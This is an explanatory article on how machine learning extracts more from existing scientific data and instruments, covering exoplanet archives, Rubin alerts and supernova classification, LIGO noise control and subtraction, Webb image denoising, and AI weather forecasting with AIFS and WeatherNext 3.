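In 2018 Christopher Shallue and Andrew Vanderburg trained a neural network on about 15,000 Kepler signals that people had labeled. They applied it to signals from 670 stars with known planets, including signals too weak for the standard search, and found two more planets. One of them, Kepler-90i, is the eighth known planet of its star. In 2022 Hamed Valizadegan and colleagues used another network, ExoMiner, to confirm 301 planets. All 301 were already listed as candidates, and the network ruled out other explanations for their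 signals.

No algorithm can lengthen Kepler's observations, which lasted about four years. In that time, a planet with a one-year orbit passed in front of its star about four times, and a planet with a twelve-year orbit, like Jupiter's, did so at most once.

Kepler's successor, TESS, had produced more than 7,000 planet candidates by 2025, and astronomers had confirmed roughly one in ten. They usually confirm a planet by measuring how its gravity makes its star wobble, which requires observing time on another telescope.

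### Weather records on paper

Weather services also hold many old observations that exist only on paper, so computers cannot use them. In 2019 Stefan Brönnimann and colleagues published an inventory of several thousand early weather records, mostly from before 1850, about half of which had never been digitized.

In March 2020 Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, asked the public to transcribe 65,000 scanned pages of British and Irish rainfall measurements. About 16,000 volunteers typed in 5.28 million monthly values in 16 days. The results extended the UK's national rainfall series from 1862 back to 1836.

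Rescued data can also change estimates of today's risks. Hawkins and colleagues added old pressure readings to a reanalysis of a storm that struck Britain and Ireland in February 1903. The improved reconstruction shows some of the strongest winds on record in parts of England and Wales, which matters when planning for the worst storm a building might face.

Software that reads handwriting can do most of the typing, but people still have to find the logbooks and photograph them before the paper decays.

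### Rubin's alerts

The Rubin Observatory produces so much data that astronomers need automatic analysis from the start. It takes an image about every 40 seconds and sends it from Chile to California. Software there subtracts from each image a template, which combines earlier images of the same area taken through the same color filter. Stars and galaxies that have not changed cancel out, leaving only what has moved, brightened or faded. According to the observatory, each change triggers a public alert within two minutes.

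The subtraction is imperfect. Cosmic rays, detector faults and slight misalignments leave spots that look like new stars. These can outnumber real detections by ten to one, according to the Vera C. Rubin Observatory Team's *Alert Production with the Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (2026), so a machine learning program scores each detection for reliability. At that ratio, even a program that rejected 99% of the false detections would leave one false detection for every ten real ones.

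An alert is a packet of data about a single change. It contains the new measurement, Rubin's other measurements of the same object from the previous 12 months, and small cutouts of the new image, the template and the difference between them. Astronomers can often judge an event from the packet without searching the observatory's database.

Rubin sent its first 800,000 public alerts on the night of February 24, 2026. The night was atypical because the telescope was photographing three fields hundreds of times that week as a test, according to Rubin Observatory's *2026-02-27 Early Operations Update* (2026). The observatory expects to eventually send up to seven million alerts a night. At ten seconds per alert, judging one night's alerts would take about 2,400 people an eight-hour day.

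The stream is still far from that size, partly because Rubin can send alerts only where it has templates. In May 2026, templates in the best-covered filter covered 1,444 square degrees, about 8% of the main survey area (Rubin Observatory's *Observations*). Closures have also reduced observing time. A record storm forced staff to evacuate the summit on July 14, two weeks after the survey began, and they had not returned ten days later (Rubin Observatory's *LSST Update 2026-07-24*, 2026). In November the telescope lost eleven nights to a repair of the camera's cooling system. When observing resumed, the software found 23,301 good detections in 17 exposures (Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)*, 2026). At that rate, a night of 1,000 exposures would yield about 1.4 million detections.

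The alerts go to brokers, software services that sort them for astronomers. The alerts are so large that only seven brokers can receive the full stream directly, and two more services get their alerts from those seven. A broker compares each alert with catalogs of known objects and estimates what kind of object caused it. Astronomers can set filters, for example to receive only new points of light that lie near a galaxy and have brightened for two nights in a row.

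### The shortage of spectra

Many alerts come from asteroids and variable stars and need no further attention. A possible supernova, or exploding star, usually needs follow-up with another telescope. Astronomers most often want a spectrum, which spreads the light out by wavelength and shows what the explosion contains and how far away it is. Hydrogen usually points to the collapse of a massive star. Silicon without hydrogen points to a type Ia supernova, the explosion of a small, dense star called a white dwarf. Cosmologists use type Ia supernovae to measure distances. Astronomers have to take the spectrum within weeks, before the supernova fades.

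Astronomers expect Rubin to discover about a million supernovae a year. In recent years they have reported around 20,000 possible supernovae and similar events annually to an international database, and have classified 2,000 to 2,500 of them from spectra. TiDES, a survey that will use the new 4MOST spectrograph in Chile, plans to observe about 30,000 such events over five years, or 6,000 a year. That would bring the total to about 8,500 spectra a year, enough for fewer than one in 100 of Rubin's supernovae, or fewer than one in 50 if other programs doubled the total.

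Most of Rubin's discoveries are also very faint. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which an increase of five means 100 times less light. The Bright Transient Survey in California, which provides most of today's classifications, concentrates on supernovae brighter than magnitude 18.5. Wyrzykowski (2026), in *LSST alerts in BHTOM*, told the members of a follow-up network that most of Rubin's new objects were between magnitude 21 and 23, and that only some were bright enough for their telescopes.

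A supernova of magnitude 22.5 is about 40 times fainter than one of 18.5. For such a faint object, most of the noise comes from the glow of the night sky, so the time needed to get an equally good spectrum grows with the square of the faintness. The same telescope would need about 1,600 times as long, compared with 40 times if the only noise came from the supernova's own photons.

Larger telescopes help, but there are few of them. An 8-meter telescope that spent an hour on each supernova and worked eight hours a night for 300 nights a year could observe 2,400 supernovae in that year. The world's dozen or so telescopes of 8 to 10 meters could observe about 29,000, or 3% of Rubin's total, if they did nothing else. The 4MOST spectrograph can observe about 2,400 objects at once, but supernovae bright enough for it are so far apart that only a few will be in view at a time.

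Automation has already removed much of the delay before follow-up. In October 2023 software at the Bright Transient Survey found a supernova, requested a spectrum, classified the supernova and reported the result with no human involved. In March 2026 astronomers tested the whole chain from Rubin's alerts through a broker to other telescopes. Las Cumbres Observatory, a worldwide network of robotic telescopes, returned data within 30 minutes of a request. Such systems waste less telescope time and can choose better targets, but they do not add observing time, so if better classifiers find ten times as many promising supernovae, most of them will fade before a telescope is free.

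### Classifying supernovae from images alone

The alternative is to classify supernovae without a spectrum. Rubin's repeated images provide a light curve for each supernova, a record of how its brightness changes in each color. Type Ia supernovae brighten and fade in a characteristic way, which a neural network can learn to recognize.

The Dark Energy Survey, which used a telescope in Chile from 2013 to 2019, based its first cosmological results from supernovae on 207 type Ia explosions that astronomers had confirmed with spectra. Its final analysis, in 2024, used about eight times as many, 1,635, which software had classified from their light curves. The team found that supernovae of the wrong type added little to the overall uncertainty.

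With the classifier, astronomers no longer needed a spectrum of each supernova before it faded. They still needed a spectrum of its host galaxy to establish its distance, but a galaxy does not fade, so they could observe it years later, along with hundreds of others at once.

Classifiers do worse on objects unlike their training examples. In a 2018 competition based on simulated Rubin data, teams received about 8,000 labeled objects, mostly bright ones, and had to classify about 3.5 million others. Kyle Boone, the winner, made up for the shortage of faint examples by creating dimmer, noisier copies of the bright ones. Given a type Ia supernova and an object of another type, his program rated the supernova as more likely to be type Ia about 96% of the time. The organizers had also left several rare types out of the labeled data, and the leading entries recognized them poorly.

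Light curves can therefore replace most spectra in large studies of common supernovae. Astronomers will still want a spectrum of anything that looks new, and of a sample of faint supernovae to check that the classifier works on them.

### A test for an analysis bottleneck

Researchers can test whether a field is short of analysis or of measurements by adding analysts or algorithms while keeping the archive fixed. If the same effort keeps producing discoveries at a steady rate, analysis is the bottleneck. If each search finds much less than the one before, the archive is running out of discoveries and the field needs new measurements.

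The rainfall project was clearly limited by analysis, since doubling the volunteers could double the number of values typed in until the pages ran out. Kepler's archive seems closer to exhaustion. Its final official catalog, in 2017, listed 4,034 possible planets, of which only 219 were new. ExoMiner's 301 planets fit this pattern, because the network confirmed old candidates instead of finding new ones.

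The Hubble archive probably contains many more anomalies. About 88% of the objects that O'Ryan and Gómez inspected were real anomalies, which suggests that they stopped well before reaching the last ones on the network's list. Inspecting the next 5,000 cutouts would show how quickly that share falls.

Two independent searches of the same archive can also provide an estimate of what remains, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. If the first search finds a objects, the second finds b, and m objects appear in both, then:

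total ≈ a × b / m

If two searches of the same archive find 100 and 80 objects, with 40 in common, the estimated total is about 200, and the searches have found 140 of them. If they have 76 in common, the estimated total is only about 105, and they have found 104. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same faint objects, as two networks trained on the same examples probably would.

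The result also depends on what counts as a discovery. Another hundred merging galaxies would add little to the thousands already known, whereas another hundred gravitational lenses would be valuable if follow-up confirmed them. For Rubin, astronomers could compare how many unusual supernovae they understand after adding a classifier and after adding a spectrograph. They would have to do this while the survey is running, because nobody can take a spectrum of a supernova that has already faded.

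## Machine learning that makes existing instruments more sensitive

Besides searching archives, researchers use machine learning to get cleaner measurements from the instruments they already have. Reducing noise before the instrument records anything gives them data with more information, while cleaning up the data afterwards can only help them use the recorded information better or add assumptions of their own. Scientists at the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO have tried both.

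### How steadying the mirrors adds noise

LIGO's two detectors are in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Even a loud gravitational wave has the same effect on them as moving a mirror by about 10⁻¹⁹ meters. Tides and ground vibrations disturb the mirrors roughly ten trillion times as much, according to *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025).

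The mirrors hang from chains of pendulums, which block most vibrations above 10 hertz (cycles per second) but let slower ones through. The laser light in the arms also pushes on the mirrors hard enough to twist them out of line. LIGO therefore needs feedback control, in which sensors measure the mirrors' angles, a program called a controller calculates a correction, and actuators apply it.

The sensors work well for motions up to a few hertz. Between 10 and 30 hertz, their own noise is far larger than any real tilt of the mirrors. The controller responds to this noise as if the mirrors had moved, and its corrections shake them, which can hide gravitational waves of the same frequencies.

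A weaker controller would add less noise, but the mirrors might swing out of alignment, and getting the detector working again takes 30 to 90 minutes. Engineers want strong control below 3 hertz and almost none above 10. There is a theoretical limit to how sharply a conventional linear controller can make that change. Tuning one by hand takes weeks or months, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO*.

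### Deep Loop Shaping

In September 2025, researchers from Google DeepMind, LIGO and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy described Deep Loop Shaping, a new way to design controllers, in *Science*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the score each one receives.

The researchers first measured how Livingston's mirrors respond to the actuators and built a simulation from the results. In the simulation, a neural network received the last second of sensor readings and computed a new correction 256 times a second. The researchers used filters to separate the network's behavior by frequency and gave it separate scores for keeping slow tilts small, staying quiet between 8 and 30 hertz, and staying quiet at higher frequencies. They multiplied the scores together, so failing at any one task brought the total close to zero. They also varied the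 strength of the simulated ground vibrations up to fivefold to prepare the network for conditions at the real detector.

On December 5, 2024, the network controlled Livingston's most difficult mirror-alignment loop for about 12 minutes. It injected less than a thirtieth as much noise as the standard controller between 10 and 30 hertz, and as little as a hundredth in parts of that band. An earlier network ran longer, for 55 minutes in August 2024, but reduced the noise only about fourfold.

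In the tests, the mirrors stayed stable under the network, but their remaining tilt was about three times as large as under the standard controller. The network's noise was also less steady, and its brief bursts could cause false alarms if LIGO's other noise falls.

A neural network may not be necessary. In simulations, computer-optimized linear controllers performed about as well, but they reacted too violently to sudden disturbances for the team to risk using them on the real detector. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) proposes another method that doesn't use a neural network.

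The team hoped to make Deep Loop Shaping part of LIGO's routine operations, according to Cosmic Log's *AI tool is built to boost the hunt for gravitational waves* (2025). In January 2026, control noise still limited both detectors at low frequencies, according to *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*.

The detectors were offline for upgrades by April, and LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA's *LIGO, VIRGO AND KAGRA OBSERVING RUN PLANS* (2026) scheduled a six-month run to start in late October or mid-November. Using the network more widely would also take more training, because it has controlled only one loop at LIGO, and Google DeepMind (2025) says the observatory relies on thousands of control systems.

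### What a longer range is worth

A gravitational-wave detector measures the height of a wave, which falls in proportion to distance. Halving the noise at every frequency therefore doubles the range. The volume of space within range grows as the cube of the range, and so does the number of events if they are spread evenly:

events ∝ range³

A 10% longer range gives about 33% more events (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). LIGO and its partner detectors found some 250 signals between May 2023 and November 2025, according to EGO's *LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA complete the richest observation run to date* (2025). With 10% more range, they would have found about 330. The rule is less exact for the most distant black holes, because the universe has expanded while their waves were traveling and the rate of mergers has changed over time.

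Reducing control noise thirtyfold extends LIGO's range by much less than thirtyfold, because the other noise remains. Independent sources of noise combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the control noise at 20 hertz is 3 units and all other noise is 4, so the total is 5. Without the control noise, the total would be 4, and LIGO could detect a 20-hertz wave from 25% farther away. A tenfold reduction in control noise would achieve almost all of that gain, since it would lower the total to 4.01.

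The benefit also depends on the source. Mergers of black holes with hundreds of times the Sun's mass give off their strongest waves at low frequencies, so detecting them would benefit the most. For two neutron stars, the main benefit would be an earlier warning. Their waves pass 10 hertz about 17 minutes before the stars collide and 30 hertz about a minute before. Buchli and colleagues say better sensitivity in this band could double the warning time astronomers have to point telescopes at the collision.

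### Noise that needs new hardware

Reducing quantum noise and thermal noise still requires new hardware. Quantum noise comes from the randomness of photons. They arrive at random, which blurs the measurement at high frequencies, and they push the mirrors at random, which matters at low frequencies. A stronger laser reduces the blur but increases the random pushing. LIGO already uses specially prepared "squeezed" light to reduce this noise, and further gains depend on better optics. Thermal noise comes from the vibration of atoms in the mirrors and their coatings. Reducing it takes better coatings or colder mirrors.

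Heat from the laser also distorts the mirrors' shape. Physics World's *Thermal imaging technique helps overcome a major problem for gravitational-wave astronomy* (2026) describes a way to correct the distortion using a thermal camera pointed at the mirrors. According to Thompson's *A Thermal Camera Trick Could Let LIGO See Twice as Far* (2026), this could improve LIGO's next upgrade by up to 31% and let it detect neutron-star collisions tens of millions of light-years farther away. LIGO can already detect them from about 500 million light-years away, so the gain would be far smaller than the doubling in the headline.

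The planned upgrades matter more than any software gain so far. A chart from LIGO (2025) puts the range for neutron-star collisions at 150 to 160 megaparsecs in the last long run and the target for the next at 240 to 325. (A megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years.) Going from 160 to 240 would give 3.4 times as many events. But the schedule is under review, and Shawhan warned in a presentation on LIGO's plans that US funding cuts would delay some components.

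AI can also help design the hardware. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used AI to search for new arrangements of a detector's optical parts. They published more than 50 designs that outperformed existing plans for next-generation detectors under constraints they considered realistic.

So far these designs have been tested only in simulation, and none has been built. Each would also need its own controllers, and Caltech Experimental Gravity describes designing the layout and controllers together as an open research problem.

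### Subtracting noise after the measurement

LIGO's scientists also remove noise from data they have already recorded. Extra sensors around the detector, called witnesses, record disturbances such as vibrations. A program learns how each disturbance affects the gravitational-wave data, then predicts the resulting noise and subtracts it.

Reissel, Lantz and colleagues (2026), in *From Post Hoc Subtraction to Source Suppression*, report that a neural network called Coherence DeepClean increased the volume LIGO can search by 4.3%, equivalent to 1.4% more range. According to *Calibration of the AdvancedVirgo+ Gravitational Wave Detector* (2026), subtracting noise without a neural network added 0.5 to 1 megaparsec to the range of Virgo, a similar detector in Italy. That range was 50 to 60 megaparsecs, so the gain would give roughly 3% to 6% more events.

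Subtraction can remove only noise that a witness sensor has recorded, and by the data processing inequality it cannot add information. Deep Loop Shaping instead changes what the detector records. Reissel and colleagues want to do this too, by predicting how slow ground vibrations will move the platforms that support the mirrors. They estimate that building these predictions into LIGO's control system could reduce the platforms' remaining motion by up to a factor of ten.

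### Fainter galaxies from the same exposures

Astronomers usually photograph a faint field many times and average the exposures. Averaging reduces independent noise by a factor of the square root of the number of exposures. But neighboring pixels and successive exposures share some of their noise, so a program that learns the patterns in that noise can remove more of it than averaging does.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues built such a program, ASTERIS, for the James Webb Space Telescope (*Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising*, 2026). They trained it on sets of 16 exposures of the same field. The network received eight of them and had to predict the other eight. The sky was the same in both halves but the random noise differed, so the best prediction was the sky without the noise. The network could therefore learn to remove noise without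 seeing a noise-free image.

In tests with artificial stars, ASTERIS could find 90% of stars that were one magnitude (about 2.5 times) fainter than those averaging could find at the same rate. Averaging would take about six times the exposure time to match this.

The researchers also tested ASTERIS on real galaxies. In one crowded field, averaging 168 exposures, or 39 hours of observing, revealed 168 objects. With eight of those exposures, averaging recovered 50 of the objects and ASTERIS recovered 93. The software helped substantially, but it still missed 75 objects that the full set of exposures revealed.

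Some of this gain comes from ASTERIS's training rather than from the eight exposures. It learned what Webb's images usually look like and uses this as a prior. When the researchers applied the Webb version to images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, it produced some false objects, and they had to train a separate version. Feeding ASTERIS copies of the same exposure also increased false detections, because the noise then repeated just as a real object would.

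### Repairing Webb's interferometer

Webb can also work as an interferometer, which helps astronomers find planets very close to their stars. Light passes through a mask with seven holes and combines into a pattern of fringes. Astronomers compare a star's pattern with that of a reference star, and a faint companion shows up as a small difference.

After launch, the interferometer performed worse than expected. *The JWST Early Release Science Program for Direct Observations of Exoplanetary Systems* (2023) identified charge spilling between pixels as a likely cause. When a pixel fills with electric charge, some of the new charge goes into its neighbors, so bright stars look slightly wider than faint ones, which spoils comparisons between stars of different brightness. The paper estimated that proper calibration would reveal companions 9 to 10 magnitudes fainter than their stars.

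In *AMIGO*, Desdoigts, Pope and colleagues (2025) achieved this by modeling the whole instrument, from the arriving light to the raw detector readings. Most of the model is ordinary physics. A small neural network with 8,150 adjustable numbers predicts how the charge moves, and the surrounding equations let it move charge only between nearby pixels, without creating or destroying any. The researchers argue that if the network is wrong, the model will fit the data badly instead of producing a false planet detection.

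With this correction, they detected a known companion of the star HD 206893 that is nearly 10 magnitudes (10,000 times) fainter than the star and only 0.1 arcseconds from it. A common rule of thumb puts the faintest detectable companion, as a fraction of the star's brightness, at:

√(100/N)

Here N is the number of photons collected. With the 5.3 billion photons in the largest of the three datasets for this star, the limit is about 9.7 magnitudes. The software has therefore recovered nearly all the sensitivity lost to the flaw. Detecting companions ten times fainter would take 100 times as many photons.

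Software could do more for Webb than for Hubble's blurred images because the charge moved only a short distance and in a predictable way.

Astronomers have since used AMIGO to look for unknown planets. *A Candidate Innermost Fifth Planet In the HR 8799 System* (2026) reports a possible new planet around a star with four known ones.

### Invented features and injection tests

A denoising network can turn a random cluster of bright pixels into a convincing galaxy because it has learned what galaxies look like. It can also smooth away a real object unlike anything in its training data, and the cleaned image may show no sign of either error.

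Researchers check for such errors with injection tests. They add artificial signals of known strength to real, noisy data, run the full analysis, and compare the results with what they added. Completeness is the share of the artificial signals that the analysis finds, and purity is the share of its detections that are genuine. If researchers inject 1,000 stars and the program reports 900 of them plus 100 that do not exist, completeness and purity are both 90%.

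Guo and colleagues added 50,000 artificial stars to real Webb images, then denoised the images with ASTERIS. At 90% purity, meaning that 90% of detections were real, ASTERIS detected stars more than 1.5 magnitudes fainter than averaging did, so the gain did not come merely from mistaking more noise for stars.

But purity depends on how common the real objects are. If the stars in the example were 100 times rarer, the program would find nine real ones and still report about 100 false ones, so purity would fall to 8%. The ASTERIS test put 25 artificial stars in each patch of sky about 5 arcseconds wide. When the researchers then used the program to search for galaxies from the universe's first 600 million years or so, they found 162 candidates, about three times as many as earlier studies but only one for every seven or eight patches of that size.

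To guard against false candidates, the researchers required each galaxy to be visible at longer wavelengths and missing at shorter ones, a pattern random noise rarely produces. ASTERIS also recovered all the galaxies in the field that earlier spectra had confirmed. In one case, the cleaner image showed that an apparently distant galaxy was probably much closer. But about three quarters of the candidates are new, and astronomers will need spectra or deeper images to confirm them.

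An injection test also checks only the kinds of signal that researchers inject. A program that preserves pointlike stars may not preserve a faint galaxy with an unusual shape. Researchers should inject shapes that were absent from the training data, and also run the program on fields with no injected signals to count its false detections.

Gravitational-wave researchers add simulated signals, called injections, to their data to check that removing noise does not also remove real waves. *Mitigation of Incoherent Spectral Lines via Adaptive Coherence Analysis* (2026) describes a method for removing noise at narrow frequencies that does not appear consistently in both LIGO detectors. The researchers tested whether they could still recover injections afterwards.

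LIGO's scientists have also tested their instruments and colleagues together. In September 2010, a small team secretly moved the mirrors as a merger of two massive objects would. Hundreds of researchers analyzed the signal for six months and prepared a paper announcing a discovery before learning in March 2011 that it was a test.

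## Weather forecasting: learning from decades of observations

Weather forecasting is the strongest success so far in getting more from existing data through better analysis. Forecasts traditionally gained about one day per decade, according to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), so a five-day forecast became as accurate as a four-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Neural networks trained on past weather have gained 0.5 to 1.5 days over a leading physics-based model that starts from the same observations. This was possible because meteorologists had already turned decades of scattered measurements into a complete record of the atmosphere.

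### Data assimilation

A forecast has to start from the present state of the whole atmosphere, and nobody measures most of it. Forecasters estimate that state by data assimilation, which combines new observations with the previous forecast. Suppose the previous forecast put the temperature in a town at 10 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer there reads 13 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C. The best estimate weights each value by one over the square of its error:

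(10/2² + 13/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 12.4 °C

The typical error of this estimate is about 0.9 °C, smaller than either of the original errors.

The reading also improves the estimate for places without a thermometer. Forecast errors in neighboring places tend to be similar, because a misplaced warm front affects them all. If the errors in the town and in a village 50 km away have a correlation of 0.8, the 2.4 °C correction in the town implies a correction of about 1.9 °C in the village. Errors in different quantities are also correlated, so a pressure reading can correct the estimated wind.

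ECMWF, the European forecasting center, uses a method called 4D-Var that processes 12 hours of observations together. A program searches for the state of the atmosphere from which a physics model would best reproduce all the observations, without differing from the previous forecast by more than that forecast's usual errors justify. Many satellites measure microwave or infrared radiation instead of temperature, so the program calculates the radiation that a trial atmosphere would have sent to each satellite and compares it with the measurement. The final estimate, called an analysis, supplies the initial conditions for the next forecast.

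### ERA5

The ERA5 reanalysis applies ECMWF's 2016 forecasting system to observations from 1940 to the present, at a resolution of about 30 km. ECMWF uses the same system throughout so that software upgrades do not create false trends in the record. ERA5's successor, ERA6, is due in 2027.

ERA5 contains far more numbers than anyone measured. Its 30 km grid has more than 500,000 points at each of 137 heights, so temperature, humidity and the two horizontal components of the wind alone come to about 300 million numbers at any time. For 2018, ERA5 used about 12 million observations in each 12-hour period, or one for every 25 of those numbers. The physics model supplies the rest. *Learning from nature* (2025) points out that networks trained on a reanalysis such as ERA5 implicitly learn the physical relationships that filled the gaps.

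According to ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution*, most of the leading AI weather models learned from ERA5. Nearly all of them also need a physics-based system to produce their initial conditions each day, so they have replaced only the forecasting step.

### How a network learns to step the atmosphere forward

ECMWF's own network is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, or AIFS, which went into routine operation in February 2025. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe its three parts in *AIFS*. An encoder condenses the weather on the original grid into lists of numbers on an internal grid. A processor passes information between nearby points, and a decoder converts the result back into temperatures, winds and other quantities.

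*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes how ECMWF trains the network. In the first stage, the network receives past states of the atmosphere from ERA5 and predicts the state six hours later. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between its prediction and the ERA5 data for that time. In the second stage, the network works from its own predictions for up to 12 steps, or 72 hours, and learns to keep its errors from building up. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which a single graphics processor can complete within minutes.

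The network can forecast more accurately than a physics model because physics models are imperfect too. Many clouds and most turbulence are smaller than the cells of a global model's grid, so modelers represent their effects with approximate formulas. A network can learn from the record of past weather what usually happened next.

Meteorologists had long considered forecasting from analogs, which means finding a past day that resembles today and seeing what followed. In 1969 Edward Lorenz estimated that the weather of a whole hemisphere would take impractically long to come close to repeating itself. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, suggest that AI models avoid this problem by finding and generalizing local analogs. A cold front crossing France has many more precedents than the weather of the Northern Hemisphere on one day.

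Training on squared error also blurs forecasts. If a storm could pass either north or south of a city, predicting a weak storm on both tracks gives a lower average error than choosing one. Developers instead train some newer systems to produce many different forecasts, using a score that rewards a realistic spread.

### WeatherNext 3

Google's WeatherNext 3, which Rasp and colleagues described in September 2026, produces 64 such forecasts at a time, each reaching 15 days ahead. It learned from ERA5 data for 1959 to 2015 and from ECMWF's operational analyses for later years. Its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, used data only from 1979 onward.

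WeatherNext 3 also takes in satellite images directly. ECMWF produces a new global analysis every six hours and needs time to process it, so the latest one available is always 6 to 12 hours old. Images from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, arrive within about an hour, so WeatherNext 3 can start a new forecast every hour. For rain, hourly updates gained 2 to 3 hours over six-hourly ones. This part of the improvement came from fresher measurements, since it roughly equals the average reduction in the age of the data.

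In tests on the weather of 2024, WeatherNext 3's errors above the surface were roughly 5% lower than WeatherNext 2's, which is equivalent to about six hours of extra lead time. At the historical rate of one day per decade, a gain of that size would have taken two and a half years, but WeatherNext 3 came a little over a year after WeatherNext 2. In a six-week comparison in July and August 2026, its upper-air errors in the first week of the forecast were about 10% lower than those of the latest version of AIFS that produces multiple forecasts.

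How much WeatherNext 3 improves rain forecasts depends on the measurements used to check them. Its short-range errors were up to 60% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and WeatherNext 2 when checked against satellite estimates, 30% lower against US radar and 10% lower against rain gauges. The radar and gauges are fairer tests because WeatherNext 3 had trained on the same satellite product. Its individual forecasts also contain faint hexagonal patterns, which come from the network's internal grid.

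A specialized version of WeatherNext set a new standard for hurricane forecasts in the 2025 season. WeatherNext 2 performs about as well as that version, and WeatherNext 3 has slightly smaller errors than WeatherNext 2 in both track and wind speed. *AIFS-TC* (2026) describes a simple correction, learned from past errors, that makes AIFS's forecasts of hurricane strength competitive with the best operational ones.

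### Withholding observations

An observation denial experiment measures how much one kind of observation contributes to a forecast by leaving it out. In *A comparison of observing system experiments*, Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) at ECMWF report what they believe is the first systematic set of such experiments with an AI forecasting system. They compared the AI system, AIFS, with ECMWF's physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

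The experiments covered June to August 2022 and December 2022 to February 2023. The researchers first ran data assimilation with all the observations, then repeated it four times, each time leaving out one type: conventional observations (from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys), satellite microwave measurements, satellite infrared measurements, or radio occultation. AIFS and the IFS then made ten-day forecasts from the same initial conditions, so any difference between their forecasts came from the forecasting step.

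With all the observations, AIFS's errors were mostly 10% to 25% lower than the physics model's in the middle and upper parts of the troposphere, the layer where most weather happens. The table shows the resulting gain in lead time for forecasts five days ahead. For example, in the southern region AIFS's five-day forecasts were about as good as the physics model's four-day ones.

| Region | AIFS's gain over the physics model | Most damaging loss for AIFS |
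|---|---|---|
| North of 20°N | About half a day | Conventional observations |
| Tropics | About a day and a half | Conventional observations |
| South of 20°S | About one day | Microwave measurements |

Removing any one type of observation made both systems worse, and the types ranked in a broadly similar order of importance. Conventional observations matter most in the north because most of them come from there. In the south, with its vast oceans, forecasters depend more on satellites.

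Losing conventional, microwave or infrared data usually degraded AIFS's forecasts more than the physics model's. The difference was largest in the tropics, where the percentage increase in AIFS's error for five-day forecasts of winds about 12 km up was at least twice the physics model's. The effect also lasted longer in AIFS, whose forecasts of these winds remained significantly worse through day ten without conventional or microwave data.

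Even so, removing a type of observation shortened AIFS's lead time at day five by at most about six hours outside the tropics. In the north, AIFS without any conventional observations would therefore still be roughly six hours ahead of the physics model with all of them. These results don't show that weather balloons and stations are dispensable, because the experiments removed only one type of data at a time and the remaining types could make up for some of the loss. AIFS had also trained on a record that included every type.

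Radio occultation was an exception, because losing it hurt the two systems about equally in the troposphere. Higher up, radio occultation data helped AIFS much less than they helped the physics model. The tested version of AIFS has only one level above about 16 km, and its training gives little weight to the upper levels.

### Why AIFS loses more

Bormann and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that AIFS adds less error of its own, so errors in the initial conditions make up a larger share of the total. For example, if a physics model contributes 5 units of error and the initial conditions contribute 4, and the two are independent, the total is √(5² + 4²), or 6.4. If losing some observations raises the initial-condition error by 10%, to 4.4, the total rises by 4%. An AI model that contributes only 3 units has a total error of 5, which is 22% lower, but the same loss of observations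 raises its error by 6.5%, so the observations are more valuable to the better model.

The second explanation is that AIFS received initial conditions unlike those in its training data. Removing the conventional observations changed the average state of the estimated atmosphere as well as its accuracy. Average sea-level pressure fell by up to 2 hectopascals at high latitudes, and the lower tropical atmosphere cooled by more than 0.4 °C in places. Removing other types of observations usually changed average tropospheric temperatures by less than 0.2 °C.

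A software upgrade at ECMWF demonstrated this second effect. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports that the upgrade improved the physics model's forecasts, but that starting from the new initial conditions made three AI models, AIFS, GraphCast and Aurora, less accurate. All three had received extra training on ECMWF's earlier analyses. Two models without that training, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, were hardly affected. ECMWF trained the next version of AIFS partly on data from the upgraded system.

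There is also evidence for the first explanation. AIFS lost more accuracy in June to August than in December to February, although the average initial conditions changed in both seasons. Its advantage over the physics model was also typically twice as large, in percentage terms, in June to August. Bormann and colleagues think the unfamiliar initial conditions may well matter more, especially when conventional data are missing. Retraining AIFS on analyses made without those data would help separate the two effects. Any accuracy it regained would suggest that unfamiliar inputs had caused that part of the loss, and the remaining loss would be closer to the true effect of having fewer observations.

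### Forecasting without a reanalysis

A network trained on a reanalysis also inherits its flaws. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues argue that current data assimilation does not extract all the information in satellite measurements, partly because the formulas that connect radiation to temperature and humidity are simplified. Their network, GraphDOP, uses no reanalysis. It receives 12 hours of raw observations and predicts what the instruments will measure next.

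In June 2022, GraphDOP's short-range forecasts of air temperature near the ground in the north had a typical error of 1.8 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for the physics model at the same resolution. The advantage lasted until the fourth day. GraphDOP's surface wind forecasts were better for all ten days. Higher in the northern atmosphere, the two models were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, then the physics model was better.

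ECMWF has used a related system, AIFS-DOP, to reconstruct the weather of 1981 to 2022 from observations alone. The network uses the previous 30 hours of observations for each estimate. It produced the whole 42-year record in one working day, according to ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis*. That day does not include the time spent preparing the observations and training the network. With an estimate every six hours, the record contains about 61,000 global weather maps.

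AIFS-DOP reproduced the jet streams, storm tracks, El Niño events and long-term warming. ECMWF also compared the record with observations that neither AIFS-DOP nor ERA5 had used. At the same resolution, AIFS-DOP's errors in upper-level winds were close to ERA5's. For some surface quantities, its accuracy was between those of ERA5 and the previous reanalysis, ERA-Interim.

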